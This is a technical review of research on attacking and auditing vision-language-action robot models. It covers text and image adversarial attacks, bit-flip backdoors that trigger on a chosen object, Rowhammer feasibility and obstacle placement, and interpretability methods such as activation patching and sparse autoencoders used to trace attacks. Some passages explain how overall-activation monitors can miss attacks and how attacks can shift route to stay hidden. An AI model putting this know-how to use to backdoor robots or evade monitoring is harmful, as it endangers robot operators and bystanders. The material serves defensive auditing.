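*When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that text attacks on OpenVLA were no more damaging with white-box access than without it. Words chosen using the model's gradients, which requires white-box access, caused a failure rate of 79.2%. Adding meaningless text that looked like computer code to the end of the instruction caused a failure rate of 82.3% and required no access to the model.

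Yan and colleagues also tried changes that kept the instruction readable. Vague references, such as "the one" in place of "the black bowl", led to failure 74.1% of the time. This is partly because the instruction is ambiguous, since a person might not know which object to pick up either. Making words such as "left-most" and "between" less precise led to failure 39.9% of the time.

The study gives no failure rate for unaltered instructions and used only five trials per task. In Xu and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA failed about 25% of LIBERO tasks without any attack. If the same rate applies here, the blurred wording raised the failure rate by only about 15 percentage points.

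### The link between vision and language

Attackers can disturb this link from outside by changing the image and the instruction together, so that the encoded words no longer match the right parts of the encoded image. Yan and colleagues' combined attacks made OpenVLA fail in 96 to 100% of trials, but a patch on the robot's arm caused 100% failure by itself. Since the combined attacks could not exceed that rate, we can't conclude from them that the link is weaker than the encoder.

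Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FlipVLA*, attacked the projector in OpenVLA-OFT, a small network that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. They changed 68 of the bits, the ones and zeros that store the model's weights. This created a backdoor without any training. The robot worked almost normally until a particular object, such as a red mug, came into view.

The robot's success rate fell by at most 1.5 percentage points when the object was absent. The attack scored 90 to 100% on a measure that combines how much success drops with the object in view and how well the robot still works without it. Green, blue and cyan mugs had little effect, but an orange mug lowered the robot's success rate to between 65% and 83%.

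The same number of changes to the link between the VLM and the action module also worked on GR00T N1.7, a newer model. The attacker needs the model's weights, a way to change them in the robot's memory, and a chance to put the object in front of the camera.

The projector suits this kind of attack because a few of its internal values already reveal whether a given object is in view. Suppressing any one of its values hardly changes the robot's normal actions, so the damage can stay hidden. But *FlipVLA* doesn't compare the projector with other parts of the model, so it can't show that the projector is the weakest part.

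### Memory faults and the form of the output

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of fault to compare models that produce actions in different ways. Each model's weights were 8-bit integers, a format that saves memory on a robot's own computer. Gao and colleagues used gradients to estimate which single bits, if flipped, would move the robot's actions furthest in a chosen direction, then flipped the highest-ranked ones.

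| How the model outputs actions | Model | Chosen flips that ended all success | Effect of 300 random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete tokens | OpenVLA | 3 | Success 80%, compared with 88% before |
| Continuous regression | OpenVLA-OFT | 1 | Actions almost unchanged |
| Flow matching | π0 | About 100 | Success about the same |
| Flow matching | π0.5 | 300 | Success 97%, compared with 93% before |

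These results are for LIBERO's Spatial tasks. On the other three sets, the discrete policy failed every attempt after one to five flips. It failed the long tasks after a single flip, but it had completed only half of them before the attack.

**Regression.** The last layer of a regression head computes each motor value directly from the model's internal values:

$$a_i = \sum_j W_{ij}h_j + b_i$$

Here $a_i$ is one part of the movement, $h_j$ is an internal value, and $W_{ij}$ and $b_i$ are weights. If a flip changes $W_{ij}$ by $\Delta$, $a_i$ shifts by $\Delta h_j$. This happens at every prediction, and no later layer corrects it.

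**Discrete tokens.** A discrete policy scores 256 candidates for each part of the movement and chooses the one with the highest score. A small change in the scores often has no effect, but the command changes as soon as a different candidate has the highest score. Three flips changed OpenVLA's actions only modestly at each step, but over about 200 steps that was enough to make every attempt fail.

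**Flow matching.** π0 adds ten corrections to its random starting noise:

$$a = x_1 + \sum_{k=1}^{10}\Delta t\; v_\theta(x_{t_k}, t_k, c)$$

Here, $x_1$ is the noise, $v_\theta$ is the correction the network computes, $\Delta t$ sets the correction's size and direction, and $c$ is the information from the image and instruction. A faulty weight affects all ten corrections, but later corrections may partly undo errors in earlier ones.

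Gao and colleagues worked out how much this could help. If the corrections pull neighbouring movements together at a rate of at least $\mu$, the damage is at most

$$C(\mu) = \frac{1-e^{-\mu}}{\mu}$$

times what it would be without that pull. In π0, small changes to the starting noise shrank to between 16% and 38% of their original size. Treating that shrinkage as $e^{-\mu}$ gives a $C(\mu)$ of about 0.46 to 0.64. By this rough calculation, an attacker would need about twice as many flips, which is far from the thirtyfold difference between OpenVLA and π0. Gao and colleagues themselves say that their measurements don't identify the cause.

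Three flips caused errors of similar size in a single prediction, changing OpenVLA's actions by about 62% of their usual size and π0's by about 57%. Yet OpenVLA failed every attempt, while π0 still succeeded about half as often as usual after 30 flips. The size of the error in a single prediction therefore doesn't explain the difference either, and the way errors accumulate as the robot moves probably matters more.

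π0's apparent strength also depends on the attacker's method. An earlier version of the search, which did not push the actions in a fixed direction, needed about 1,000 flips. The new version needed about 100, and a better one might need fewer. *FlipVLA*'s success with 68 flips on GR00T N1.7, which also uses flow matching, is not directly comparable. Its weights were in a 16-bit floating-point format, in which one flip can change a number far more.

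### Protecting the action head was not enough

The most damaging bits were sometimes outside the action head. In OpenVLA-OFT, they were in both the head and an early layer of the language model. When Gao and colleagues protected only the head and let the attacker search again, three bit flips still changed the actions drastically. Protecting the early layer as well, for a total of 5.3% of the weights, raised the number of flips needed to 100.

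The discrete policy had a 90% success rate before the attack. Protecting only the early layer kept the rate at 80% after three bit flips and 60% after 100, while protecting an equally large random set of weights left the rate at 10% after three flips. In π0, the damaging bits were mostly in the last layer of the action expert, but protecting 14% of the expert's weights didn't help because the attack flipped other bits instead.

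The output format therefore affects how much damage a fault does, but the fault can be outside the part that produces the output. The search on OpenVLA-OFT covered only the language model and the action head, so it doesn't show whether the vision encoder is more or less fragile.

### Could an attacker flip the right bits?

The attacker needs the exact weights and a way to change chosen bits in the robot's memory. One known method is Rowhammer, in which a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits in nearby rows change. The attacker would have to run this program on hardware that shares memory with the model. Gao and colleagues cite an attack on graphics memory that produced eight flips, more than the one to five needed for the direct models. But flipping three particular bits is much harder than producing eight flips anywhere, and which bits an attacker can reach depends on the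 device. Effective error correction in the memory would make the attack even harder.

Gao and colleagues changed the stored values in software and did not carry out a Rowhammer attack. They do not claim that anyone could cause the 100 to 300 bit flips needed to attack flow matching.

They tested the effects on a real arm, controlled by π0.5, that had to put a block in a bowl. The arm succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts with the original weights, in none after 100 chosen bits in the weights were flipped, and in 16 after 100 random bits were flipped. Nearly all the chosen bits were in the final output layer, while the random ones were spread through the model, so part of the difference may come from the layer rather than from the choice of bits within it.

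### Obstacles that no repair to the model would remove

Tang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Occluding the Solution Space*, attacked the task itself. They calculated which parts of the surrounding space a robot arm occupies most often across its possible positions, then put 5-centimetre boxes there. The attacker needs to know the arm's dimensions and joints and to see the scene, but doesn't need access to the software that controls the arm.

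| Boxes | OpenVLA, random places (%) | OpenVLA, chosen places (%) | π0.5, random places (%) | π0.5, chosen places (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.6 | 34.0 | 58.6 | 47.4 |
| 3 | 43.6 | 0 | 58.4 | 14.2 |
| 5 | 43.2 | 0 | 52.2 | 0 |

Tang and colleagues don't give the VLAs' success rates without boxes, so the total effect of the first box is unknown. Choosing its position carefully lowered the success rate by only about 11 points more than placing it randomly. With three boxes, the choice of positions made a very large difference.

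The same method defeated three classical motion planners, which use explicit geometry and no language model. With five boxes, no planner found a path in any of three test scenes. Each planner had only five seconds, so this doesn't prove that no path existed. But the result makes it unlikely that faults in a VLA's encoder, backbone or action head explain all the failures, since even a model without those faults would fail if the boxes left too little room for the arm.

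The classical planners and the VLAs also differed in how safely they failed, which the success rate doesn't measure. When the classical planners failed, they usually reported that they had found no path, and on a real arm the robot stopped safely. The VLAs often slowed down near a box, drifted into it, and then moved back and forth or got stuck. A separate check for a clear path could prevent some of those collisions even if it didn't raise the success rate.

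### Does any ranking of the parts hold?

The encoder patch and the bit flips both reduced OpenVLA's success rate to zero, so these results can't be used to rank the two attacks. Researchers could weaken both and see which stops working first, but nobody knows how many flipped bits are equivalent to a patch covering 5% of an image.

Changing the strength of the attack can even reverse the ranking of models. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) disturbed the camera images of three VLAs. RD-VLA reasons by repeatedly passing internal values through the same layers, without writing text. The table gives success rates.

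| Change to the image | OpenVLA-OFT (%) | DeepThinkVLA (%) | RD-VLA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5 | 93.0 | 89.2 |
| Random noise | 89.0 | 92.7 | 14.8 |
| Attack optimised in one step | 83.5 | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| Attack optimised in ten steps | 18.2 | 49.8 | 0 |

OpenVLA-OFT did better than DeepThinkVLA against the one-step attack and much worse against the ten-step attack. RD-VLA's result for the one-step attack overstates its robustness, because the attack was optimised on DeepThinkVLA.

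The amount of noise can also change which stage of a model looks weakest. When Trinh and colleagues added a little random noise to the motor commands instead, all three models still completed at least 76% of their tasks. With five times as much noise, none completed more than 9%. RD-VLA's vision therefore looks weaker than its action output when compared with the smaller amount of command noise, but slightly stronger when compared with the larger amount.

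Results on one model don't carry over reliably to another. Jones and colleagues' text attack worked well on OpenVLA but never worked on π0-fast. In the *AttackVLA* tests, two older patches made OpenVLA fail 94 to 100% of the time, while SpatialVLA failed only 39 to 44% of the time with them. The SpatialVLA failures may be mostly unrelated to the patches, since versions of the model trained for another experiment failed about 40% of tasks without an attack.

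In the *AttackVLA* comparison, the strongest image attack froze each of the three models more often than the text attack did. Showing whether vision is the weaker input would require a text attack that is also designed to freeze the models.

The attacks are easier to rank by the access they need. Anyone near the robot can put down boxes or a picture of an arm, and anyone who can give it instructions can add meaningless text. Designing a patch may require only a public encoder or a similar open model. Flipping chosen bits requires the robot's own weights and access to its memory. If a robot's weights are secret, an auditor should therefore start with the camera, the instructions and the space around the arm, because an attacker can reach those, even if flipping a few bits would do more damage.

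## Finding which internal layers and features drive the action

An auditor who has a VLA's weights can test its internal layers as well as its inputs. Each layer passes on a list of numbers, called activations, for every image patch, word and upcoming movement. The auditor can change some of these numbers while the model runs to find out which ones the movement depends on.

### Copying one activation at a time

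Activation patching needs two inputs that differ in only one respect, such as "put the block in the left bowl" and "put the block in the right bowl" with the same camera image. It then takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the first instruction (the clean run) and save its activations.
2. Run it on the second instruction (the corrupted run) and record the movement.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite one activation with its value from the clean run.
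4. Measure how far the movement shifts towards that of the clean run, then do the same for the next activation.

Suppose a tiny model has three internal values and computes the arm's sideways movement in centimetres, with left as positive:

$$y = 4h_1 + 6\max(0,\,h_2-1) - 9$$

The model also computes $h_3$ but never uses it.

| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ("left") | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 cm left |
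| Corrupted ("right") | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 cm right |
| Corrupted, with $h_1$ copied | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 cm right |
| Corrupted, with $h_2$ copied | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 cm left |
| Corrupted, with $h_3$ copied | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 cm right |

The two runs end 10 cm apart. Copying $h_1$ recovers 4 cm of that and copying $h_2$ recovers 6 cm. Copying $h_3$ recovers nothing, although $h_3$ differs most between the runs.

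The copying can also go the other way. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying clean values into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted values into a clean run tests whether the clean values are necessary. The results can differ if two layers each carry the word "left", because restoring either may be enough, but corrupting only one leaves the behaviour unchanged.

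The guide also warns against yes-or-no measures such as task success. When $h_1$ is copied, the arm still ends up on the wrong side, so an auditor who counted only successes would conclude that $h_1$ doesn't matter.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of measure and the way the input is corrupted can change the conclusions. Some corruptions may also push a model into states it never normally enters. An empty instruction probably risks this more than a swapped word does.

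### A cheaper estimate

Activation patching needs a separate run for every activation tested, which is too slow for a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes gradients:

$$\text{AP}(\ell) = \left(h_\ell^{\text{clean}} - h_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\right)^{\top} \nabla_{h_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}} M$$

$M$ is the measured output and $h_\ell$ holds the activations at layer $\ell$. The formula multiplies the difference in activations between the two runs by the slope of the output at the corrupted value. For $h_1$ in the tiny model, this correctly gives $1 \times 4 = 4$ cm. For $h_2$, the slope is zero as long as $h_2$ is below 1, so attribution patching would estimate $2 \times 0 = 0$ cm and miss the most important value in the model, whose true effect is 6 cm.

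*AtP* (2024) found two causes of such misses in language models. Attention can be saturated, so that a small change to an activation does almost nothing but a large one would matter. Positive and negative effects can also cancel out. As a check, the paper proposes patching random groups of the components that the estimate rated unimportant. Copying $h_2$ and $h_3$ together would move the arm by 6 cm and reveal the mistake.

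*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead flags doubtful estimates and corrects only those, using a second-order term that accounts for curvature. This correction wouldn't help with $h_2$, because the output is flat rather than curved around $h_2$'s corrupted value.

### Information a model holds but doesn't use

A probe is a small model trained to predict something from a network's activations. A probe on $h_3$ could tell "left" from "right" perfectly even if $h_3$ had no effect on the arm. Probes show that information is present, but showing that the network uses it requires an intervention such as patching.

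Individual activations are hard to interpret because a network represents more concepts than it has numbers in a layer, so each number mixes several. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Ideally, each entry, called a feature, stands for one concept. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, describe the reconstruction and the training objective as

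$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,u_i, \qquad L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i \alpha_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations and $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction. Feature $i$ has a direction $u_i$ and a strength $\alpha_i$, and $b$ is a constant. The first part of $L$ penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second penalises using many features at once.

To work out what each feature means, Ahmed and colleagues matched features to recorded facts, such as whether the gripper was about to close, and named them accordingly. They kept a name only if it was right at least 90% of the time the feature was active in new attempts. They then used a method called steering, in which they held one feature at a time at a high value while the robot ran.

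In OpenVLA, turning up a feature usually had the effect its name suggested. For 12 of 14 concepts about motion, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. In π0.5 it had the opposite effect. Turning up the feature for movement along one axis lowered the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% when random features were turned up. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions rather than to a wrong name. Either way, the feature's name reliably described when it was active but did not predict the effect of turning it up.

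The features were more useful for detecting failures than for explaining them. A monitor built on them caught 99% of π0.5's simulated failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. For OpenVLA, a language model used the features to write explanations of failures, but these named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases.

### Five ways to alter an instruction

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, used both kinds of patching to find where the instruction affects the action in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 random steps from demonstrations of LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks on which both models had been fine-tuned. The images and the robot's joint readings stayed the same, and only the instruction changed:

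- *Synonym:* a verb or noun became another word with the same meaning.
- *More general word:* as if "apple" became "fruit".
- *Reversed direction:* "the left plate" became "the right plate".
- *Absent object:* a noun became the name of something that appears in no LIBERO scene.
- *Empty instruction:* the model received no words at all.

They patched each layer of the action expert just after its attention step, where information from the instruction arrives. No robot moved in these tests, and the measure $M$ was the error in the model's prediction compared with the demonstrated movement.

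Synonyms, more general words and the names of absent objects had little effect on either model. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym for the one present. An empty instruction affected both models strongly, and a reversed direction affected them even more.

| | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| How the instruction reaches the action expert | Attention shared with the VLM | Separate attention layers, with words available only at every fourth layer |
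| Most sensitive layers | The first few, around layer 6, and after layer 12 | Layers 0 to 10, in an alternating pattern |
| Layers that stand out for reversed directions | 1 | 3, 5 and 7 |
| Reacts more to changes in | Verbs | Nouns |
| Correlation between attribution and activation patching | 0.09 | 0.95 |

GR00T's alternating pattern matches the places where it receives information from the VLM. Wulff and Cangelosi treat this link as a hypothesis because the two models also differ in other ways.

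The last row of the table casts doubt on some of the others, because the layer-by-layer results come mainly from attribution patching. That method closely tracked the real effects in GR00T but had no significant correlation with them in π0.5. For reversed directions, it estimated that π0.5's layers 2, 3, 5 and 14 had an effect close to zero, while activation patching found a large one. Activation patching on a selection of layers confirmed that π0.5's early layers matter, but an auditor should treat the rest of the π0.5 results as a list of layers to test.

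The signs of the effects are also hard to interpret, so their sizes are safer to rely on. $M$ is an error, so by the formula, restoring a helpful activation should give a negative number. Wulff and Cangelosi instead interpret negative values in the late layers as cases where the corrupted instruction improved the prediction.

An average over 10,000 steps could also hide strong reactions to particular words, such as "hot plate", which made π0.5 fail in Watts and Cui's tests.

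### A large effect from a small change

Wulff and Cangelosi also measured how much each altered instruction changed the activations overall. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs, first in the clean runs and then in the corrupted ones, and compares the two sets of similarities. In GR00T, reversing directions in the instruction had some of the largest effects on the action but left CKA almost unchanged. The other alterations changed CKA more, and an empty instruction changed it most.

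The tiny model shows how this can happen. Between the two runs, $h_3$ changes by 5 without affecting the arm, while $h_1$ changes by 1 and moves the arm 4 cm. $h_3$ would dominate a measure of overall change. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that "left" and "right" have very similar representations because they are the same kind of word and appear in similar contexts. The action expert would then have to be very sensitive to the small difference between them.

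CKA can also miss a large change. Suppose the model places "left" instructions at −1 on some internal scale and "right" instructions at +1. Swapping every "left" and "right" moves each instruction to the opposite end, but the distance between any two instructions stays the same. CKA compares only these distances, so it would show no change.

Under either explanation, a monitor that raises an alarm when activations look unusual overall could miss a change that sends the arm to the wrong side of the table.

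### How much vision and language contribute

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied over 420,000 whole attempts at tasks. It tested five VLAs on simulated tasks: π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, GR00T N1.5 and the smaller X-VLA and SmolVLA. It also included ACT, a robot policy that takes no instructions, for comparison.

The simplest test was to remove the instruction. The table gives success rates on LIBERO's Object tasks, where the scene usually reveals what to do, and on its Goal tasks, where it doesn't.

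| Model | Object, with instruction (%) | Object, without (%) | Goal, with instruction (%) | Goal, without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 12.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0 | 70.0 | 97.0 | 0 |
| X-VLA | 100 | 60.0 | 94.0 | 10.0 |
| π0.5 | 91.0 | 31.6 | 92.6 | 5.8 |
| SmolVLA | 89.2 | 0 | – | – |

Most of these models rely on the image when it reveals the task and need the instruction when it doesn't, so the share of behaviour that comes from vision or language varies. Training matters as well as design, since a version of SmolVLA trained on a different set of tasks, MetaWorld, completed 82% of the easy ones without an instruction.

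The models encoded information about the prompt even when it seemed not to affect their actions. A probe on the late layers identified the kind of prompt with over 99% accuracy. Yet when Grant and colleagues told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts.

They also argue that vision dominates, since activations from the "visual pathway" can make up for a missing instruction. When they copied activations from π0.5's VLM into attempts without an instruction, success on the Goal tasks rose from 6% to 80%. But this is weak evidence that vision dominates, because the copied activations came from runs in which the VLM had read the correct instruction, so they probably carried the meaning of the words along with the image.

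### Replaying a movement and restoring a goal

In another test, Grant and colleagues recorded a model's activations during one task and used them to replace its activations during a different task. π0.5's movements then resembled those for the recorded task more than those for the requested one in 99.6% of 1,968 attempts. Random values of the same size had no such effect. The figure was 52.1% for SmolVLA. For GR00T N1.5, it was 57.0% when they compared motor commands, but only 6.7% when they compared the velocity of the arm's tip.

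Grant and colleagues recorded activations from π0.5 as it controlled a real arm, then moved the object 10 to 15 cm. When the model ran with the recorded activations, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. The researchers conclude that the model stores movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace rather than to the objects it sees.

The test is weak evidence that VLAs memorise positions. It overwrote the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's action expert, where the action is nearly finished, with a recording from an earlier movement. When the test also reused the same starting noise, the model reproduced the recorded action exactly. An arm that receives such a recording will go to the old place whatever the model knows about objects, and without the recording π0.5 did reach for the moved object. The tests with moved objects in *LIBERO-PRO* are better evidence.

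An edit much earlier in the model is more informative. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler words of the same length and tried to restore the goal by changing the activations at one early layer of the VLM. These are the results for π0.5 on the Goal tasks:

| Instruction and edit | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 of 150 |
| Filler, no edit | 12 of 150 |
| Filler, plus the direction for the right task | 113 of 150 |
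| Filler, plus a random direction of the same size | 6 of 150 |
| Filler, plus an edit for a different task | 2 of 150 |

Here the edit supplied a goal rather than a finished action, because the rest of the model still had to plan and carry out the movement from the camera images. Similar edits worked on SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5 but not on OpenVLA-OFT. Grant and colleagues did not test whether such an edit could override a competing instruction, as an attacker would want.

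They also offer a rule for diagnosing failures in models with a separate action expert. If the robot moves confidently to the wrong place, they suspect the expert, and if it never commits to a movement, they suspect the VLM. This rule is risky because, as their own edit shows, a change in the VLM can also send the robot confidently towards a chosen goal. A card on the table that names the wrong bowl might do the same.

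### Why averaging over tokens can ruin the action

In one pass, π0.5 produces 50 successive movements, each with its own token. Some researchers average the activations over these tokens before training a sparse autoencoder. If one token represents lowering the gripper by 4 cm and a later one represents raising it by 4 cm, the average represents no vertical movement. Replacing each token's activations with that average removes the order of the movements.

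Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders and let robots act on the reconstructed activations. The table compares reconstructing each token separately with reconstructing the average.

| Model | Success without reconstruction (%) | Each token (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9 | 81.3 | 3.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4 | 80.1 | 7.3 |
| SmolVLA | 67.3 | 67.2 | 66.4 |
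| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9 | 80.0 | 82.6 |
| X-VLA | 95.2 | 50.6 | 80.4 |

Averaging was disastrous for two models, made little difference to two others and improved X-VLA's results. Grant and colleagues think the tokens in the last three models differ less from one another.

Part of the damage also came from overwriting the original activations. Keeping those activations and adding only the autoencoder's edit raised OpenVLA-OFT's success with averages from 0 to 73.3% in one matched test. This was not tried on π0.5.

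Averaging may also affect what researchers conclude about a model. Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier study of π0.5 and OpenVLA that averaged over tokens and found that most features were memorised, responding only to a few particular scenes. They reconstructed each token separately and found many features that kept their meaning in new attempts. They also named the features differently, so averaging may not be the only reason the results differ.

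### Steering a robot through its neurons

Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of data. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoided this by working with single neurons in the model's feed-forward layers. Such a layer adds up fixed vectors $w_i$, one per neuron, in proportion to how active each neuron is:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$$

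Each $w_i$ makes some words in the model's vocabulary more likely and others less likely, which gives a rough idea of its meaning. Häon and colleagues picked groups of neurons linked to words such as "slow", "fast" or "up" and fixed their activity $f_i$ at a chosen value while the model ran.

In simulation, OpenVLA's arm moved 28% further on average with the "fast" neurons turned up than with the "slow" ones. The "up" neurons in the second half of the model raised the arm much more ($0.086$ on the simulator's scale) than those in the first half, which hardly raised it ($0.007$).

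The tests with a real arm used π0-fast and only six neurons at a time. The "low" neurons made the robot carry a toy penguin closer to the table, and the "slow" neurons produced smaller movements. Both had more effect than adding "low" or "slow" to the instruction. The "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference, perhaps because the robot was already moving relatively high and fast.

These experiments show that a few neurons can influence how a robot moves, at least in some directions. But in the speed test, the arm carried out only the unmodified actions, while the software calculated what the steered model would have done at each step. The test therefore couldn't show whether a steered robot would still have finished the task.

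### A sensitive layer may not be an exposed one

An auditor can use these methods to choose further tests. If reversed directions change the action sharply, the auditor should check what happens when a sign, a second speaker or a transcription error turns "left" into "right". If an edit to one early layer can set the goal, anyone who can write to the model's memory while it runs could redirect the robot.

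Experiments that change internal layers are much weaker evidence of where an outside attacker would succeed. Someone who can only put a card on the table can't choose which layer to change, and the card may hardly affect the layer that matters most in normal use.

Patching can also miss a weak spot. It compares two runs, so any activation that is the same in both gets a score of zero. Suppose the tiny model had a fourth value, $h_4$, that moved the arm 10 cm for every unit of change but depended only on the image. If the two runs differed only in their instructions, $h_4$ would score zero, even though an adversarial patch in front of the camera might shift it.

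The layer that carries some information is also not necessarily the best place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that tracing where a language model stored a fact was a poor guide to which layers to edit to change it, because an edit elsewhere could override the fact. An attacker can also use alternative routes. In *SteerTrace*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that an attack on some WAMs took a different route through the model when it had to keep the predicted video looking normal.

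The results also apply only to the model tested. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 have similar designs and learned the same ten tasks, yet their sensitive layers differ. A builder who rents a closed VLA therefore can't learn much about its layers by studying an open one. Even a builder who has the weights can find the layers that an attack uses only by patching with the attacked input as the corrupted run.

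## Following an attack through a model to the action

Dai and colleagues patched attacked inputs in this way in eight world action models (WAMs), which predict video as well as actions. Their attack made the same faint change to the camera images in every frame and task, which pushed one component of the arm's movement towards a preset value. In simulation, it cut success rates from at least 87% to at most 11%. The attacker needs the model's weights and a way to alter images between the camera and the model, so an auditor can learn more from the study about how an attack's effects spread inside a model than about what someone standing near the robot could do.

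### An effect with a sign

The success rate is a poor guide to an attack's route, because many disturbances make a robot fail. Random noise of the same strength lowered the success rate of one model, FastWAM, from 94% to 52% on long tasks, but hardly moved the arm in the attacker's direction. Dai and colleagues therefore measured only movement towards the attacker's target:

$$T = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(|a^{*}-\alpha_h| - |a^{*}-\tilde{\alpha}_h|\right)$$

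Here $a^{*}$ is the target, $\alpha_h$ is the command at step $h$ in a clean run, $\tilde{\alpha}_h$ is the command in the run under test, and $H$ is the number of steps. $T$ is positive if the command moves towards the target and negative if it moves away.

Suppose the attacker wants the arm to go 10 cm left. It goes 2 cm left in the clean run, which is 8 cm short of the attacker's target, and 8 cm left in the attacked run, which is 2 cm short, so $T$ is $8 - 2 = 6$ cm. A disturbance that sent the arm 4 cm right might also ruin the task, but it would leave the arm 14 cm from the target, so $T$ would be $8 - 14 = -6$ cm.

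Now the auditor repeats the attacked run with some of the model's internal values restored from the clean run, and the arm goes only 3.5 cm left. The remaining effect, $T'$, is $8 - 6.5 = 1.5$ cm, so the restoration has removed

$$R = 1 - \frac{T'}{T} = 1 - \frac{1.5}{6} = 75\%$$

of the effect. This measures how *necessary* those values are to the attack. To measure how *sufficient* they are, the auditor inserts their attacked versions into the clean run. If the arm then goes 5 cm left, they reproduce $(8-5)/6 = 50\%$ of the effect by themselves.

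### Tokens, neurons and directions

In five of the eight models, the action expert takes in two groups of tokens, one for the current camera frame and one for the predicted video. Restoring the predicted-video tokens removed 61 to 94% of the attack's effect.

In one of the five, FastWAM-Joint, $T$ was about 0.68 on the model's own scale. Restoring the predicted-video tokens removed 0.436 of this, or 64%, and restoring the current-frame tokens removed 0.320, or 47%. Corrupting only the predicted-video tokens produces 53% of the effect, and corrupting only the current-frame tokens produces 36%. The other 11% appears only when both groups are corrupted, so restoring either group removes it. It is therefore counted twice, which is why the shares removed add up to 111%.

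With only two groups of tokens, restoring the current-frame tokens in an attacked run produces the same mixture of values as inserting attacked predicted-video tokens into a clean run. An auditor therefore shouldn't count the two results as separate confirmations.

Dai and colleagues next studied neurons in the part of the model that predicts video. They used gradients to estimate which neurons mattered, chose 1,024 (0.36% of those in the layers studied), and, on new images, reset them to their values without the attack. This removed 72 to 96% of the attack's effect in six models, whereas resetting 1,024 random neurons removed at most 4%. Neurons chosen without using a particular task worked just as well on that task, so the attack acted through much the same small set of neurons across tasks.

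An attack shifts the long list of numbers that each layer passes on. In the third test, researchers split that shift into separate directions and ranked them by size. The largest direction held 41 to 66% of the change, measured as squared length, but reproduced at most 7% of the attack's effect by itself. Directions 2 to 16 held only 11 to 18% of the change, but removing them cancelled 96 to 99% of the effect in seven models and 73% in the eighth, LingBot-VA. Removing 15 random directions cancelled 9 to 39%.

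Those 15 directions are necessary for the attack but far from sufficient. When Dai and colleagues kept the 64 largest directions, which include all 15, and discarded the rest, only 4 to 18% of the effect remained in the same seven models. Directions can be necessary without being sufficient when an effect needs several changes at once, because undoing any one of them stops it.

### The largest change is a poor guide

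Looking for the biggest internal change would have led an auditor to the wrong direction and the wrong neurons in these models. In every model, restoring the neurons whose activity had changed most removed far less of the effect than restoring neurons chosen with gradients.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PASA-KV*, found the same problem with a different attack, a patch in the camera image. They targeted each of FastWAM's 30 layers in turn and compared how far the layer's activations moved with how much damage followed. The action expert draws on the image through attention, which adds up the content $v_j$ of each image token in proportion to a weight $a_j$:

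$$y = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

The weights depend on other activations, called keys. The correlation with damage was only 0.32 for changes in the keys and 0.53 for changes in the content.

In the formula, if a token has a weight of 0.01, changing its content by 10 changes $y$ by 0.1. If its weight is 0.5, changing its content by 1 changes $y$ by 0.5. The smaller change has five times the effect because the action expert gives that token more weight.

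### A different attack can take a different route

The full attack in *PASA-KV* lowered FastWAM's success rate on long tasks from 92.4% to zero but left LingBot-VA's at 87.2%. A different attack, by Dai and colleagues, cut LingBot-VA's success rate to 4% on the same set of tasks, so its resistance to the *PASA-KV* attack does not show that it is robust in general.

Dai and colleagues also traced a modified version of their attack that had to keep the predicted video close to the one the model would normally produce. The table shows how much of each attack's effect they removed by restoring one group of tokens.

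| Model | First attack: predicted video (%) | First attack: current frame (%) | Constrained attack: predicted video (%) | Constrained attack: current frame (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM-Joint | 64 | 47 | 12 | 99 |
| Faster-WAM | 81 | 39 | 15 | 87 |
| OpenWAM, mutual | 61 | 76 | 9 | 95 |
| OpenWAM, action sees video | 94 | 10 | 93 | 9 |
| LingBot-VA | 83 | 2 | 76 | 2 |

In the first three models, nearly all of the effect now came through the current frame, which in the third had already mattered more than the predicted video. The constrained attack was weaker overall, but that doesn't fully explain the change. In FastWAM-Joint, the amount removed by restoring the current-frame tokens rose from 0.320 to 0.404, while the amount removed by restoring the predicted-video tokens fell from 0.436 to 0.048.

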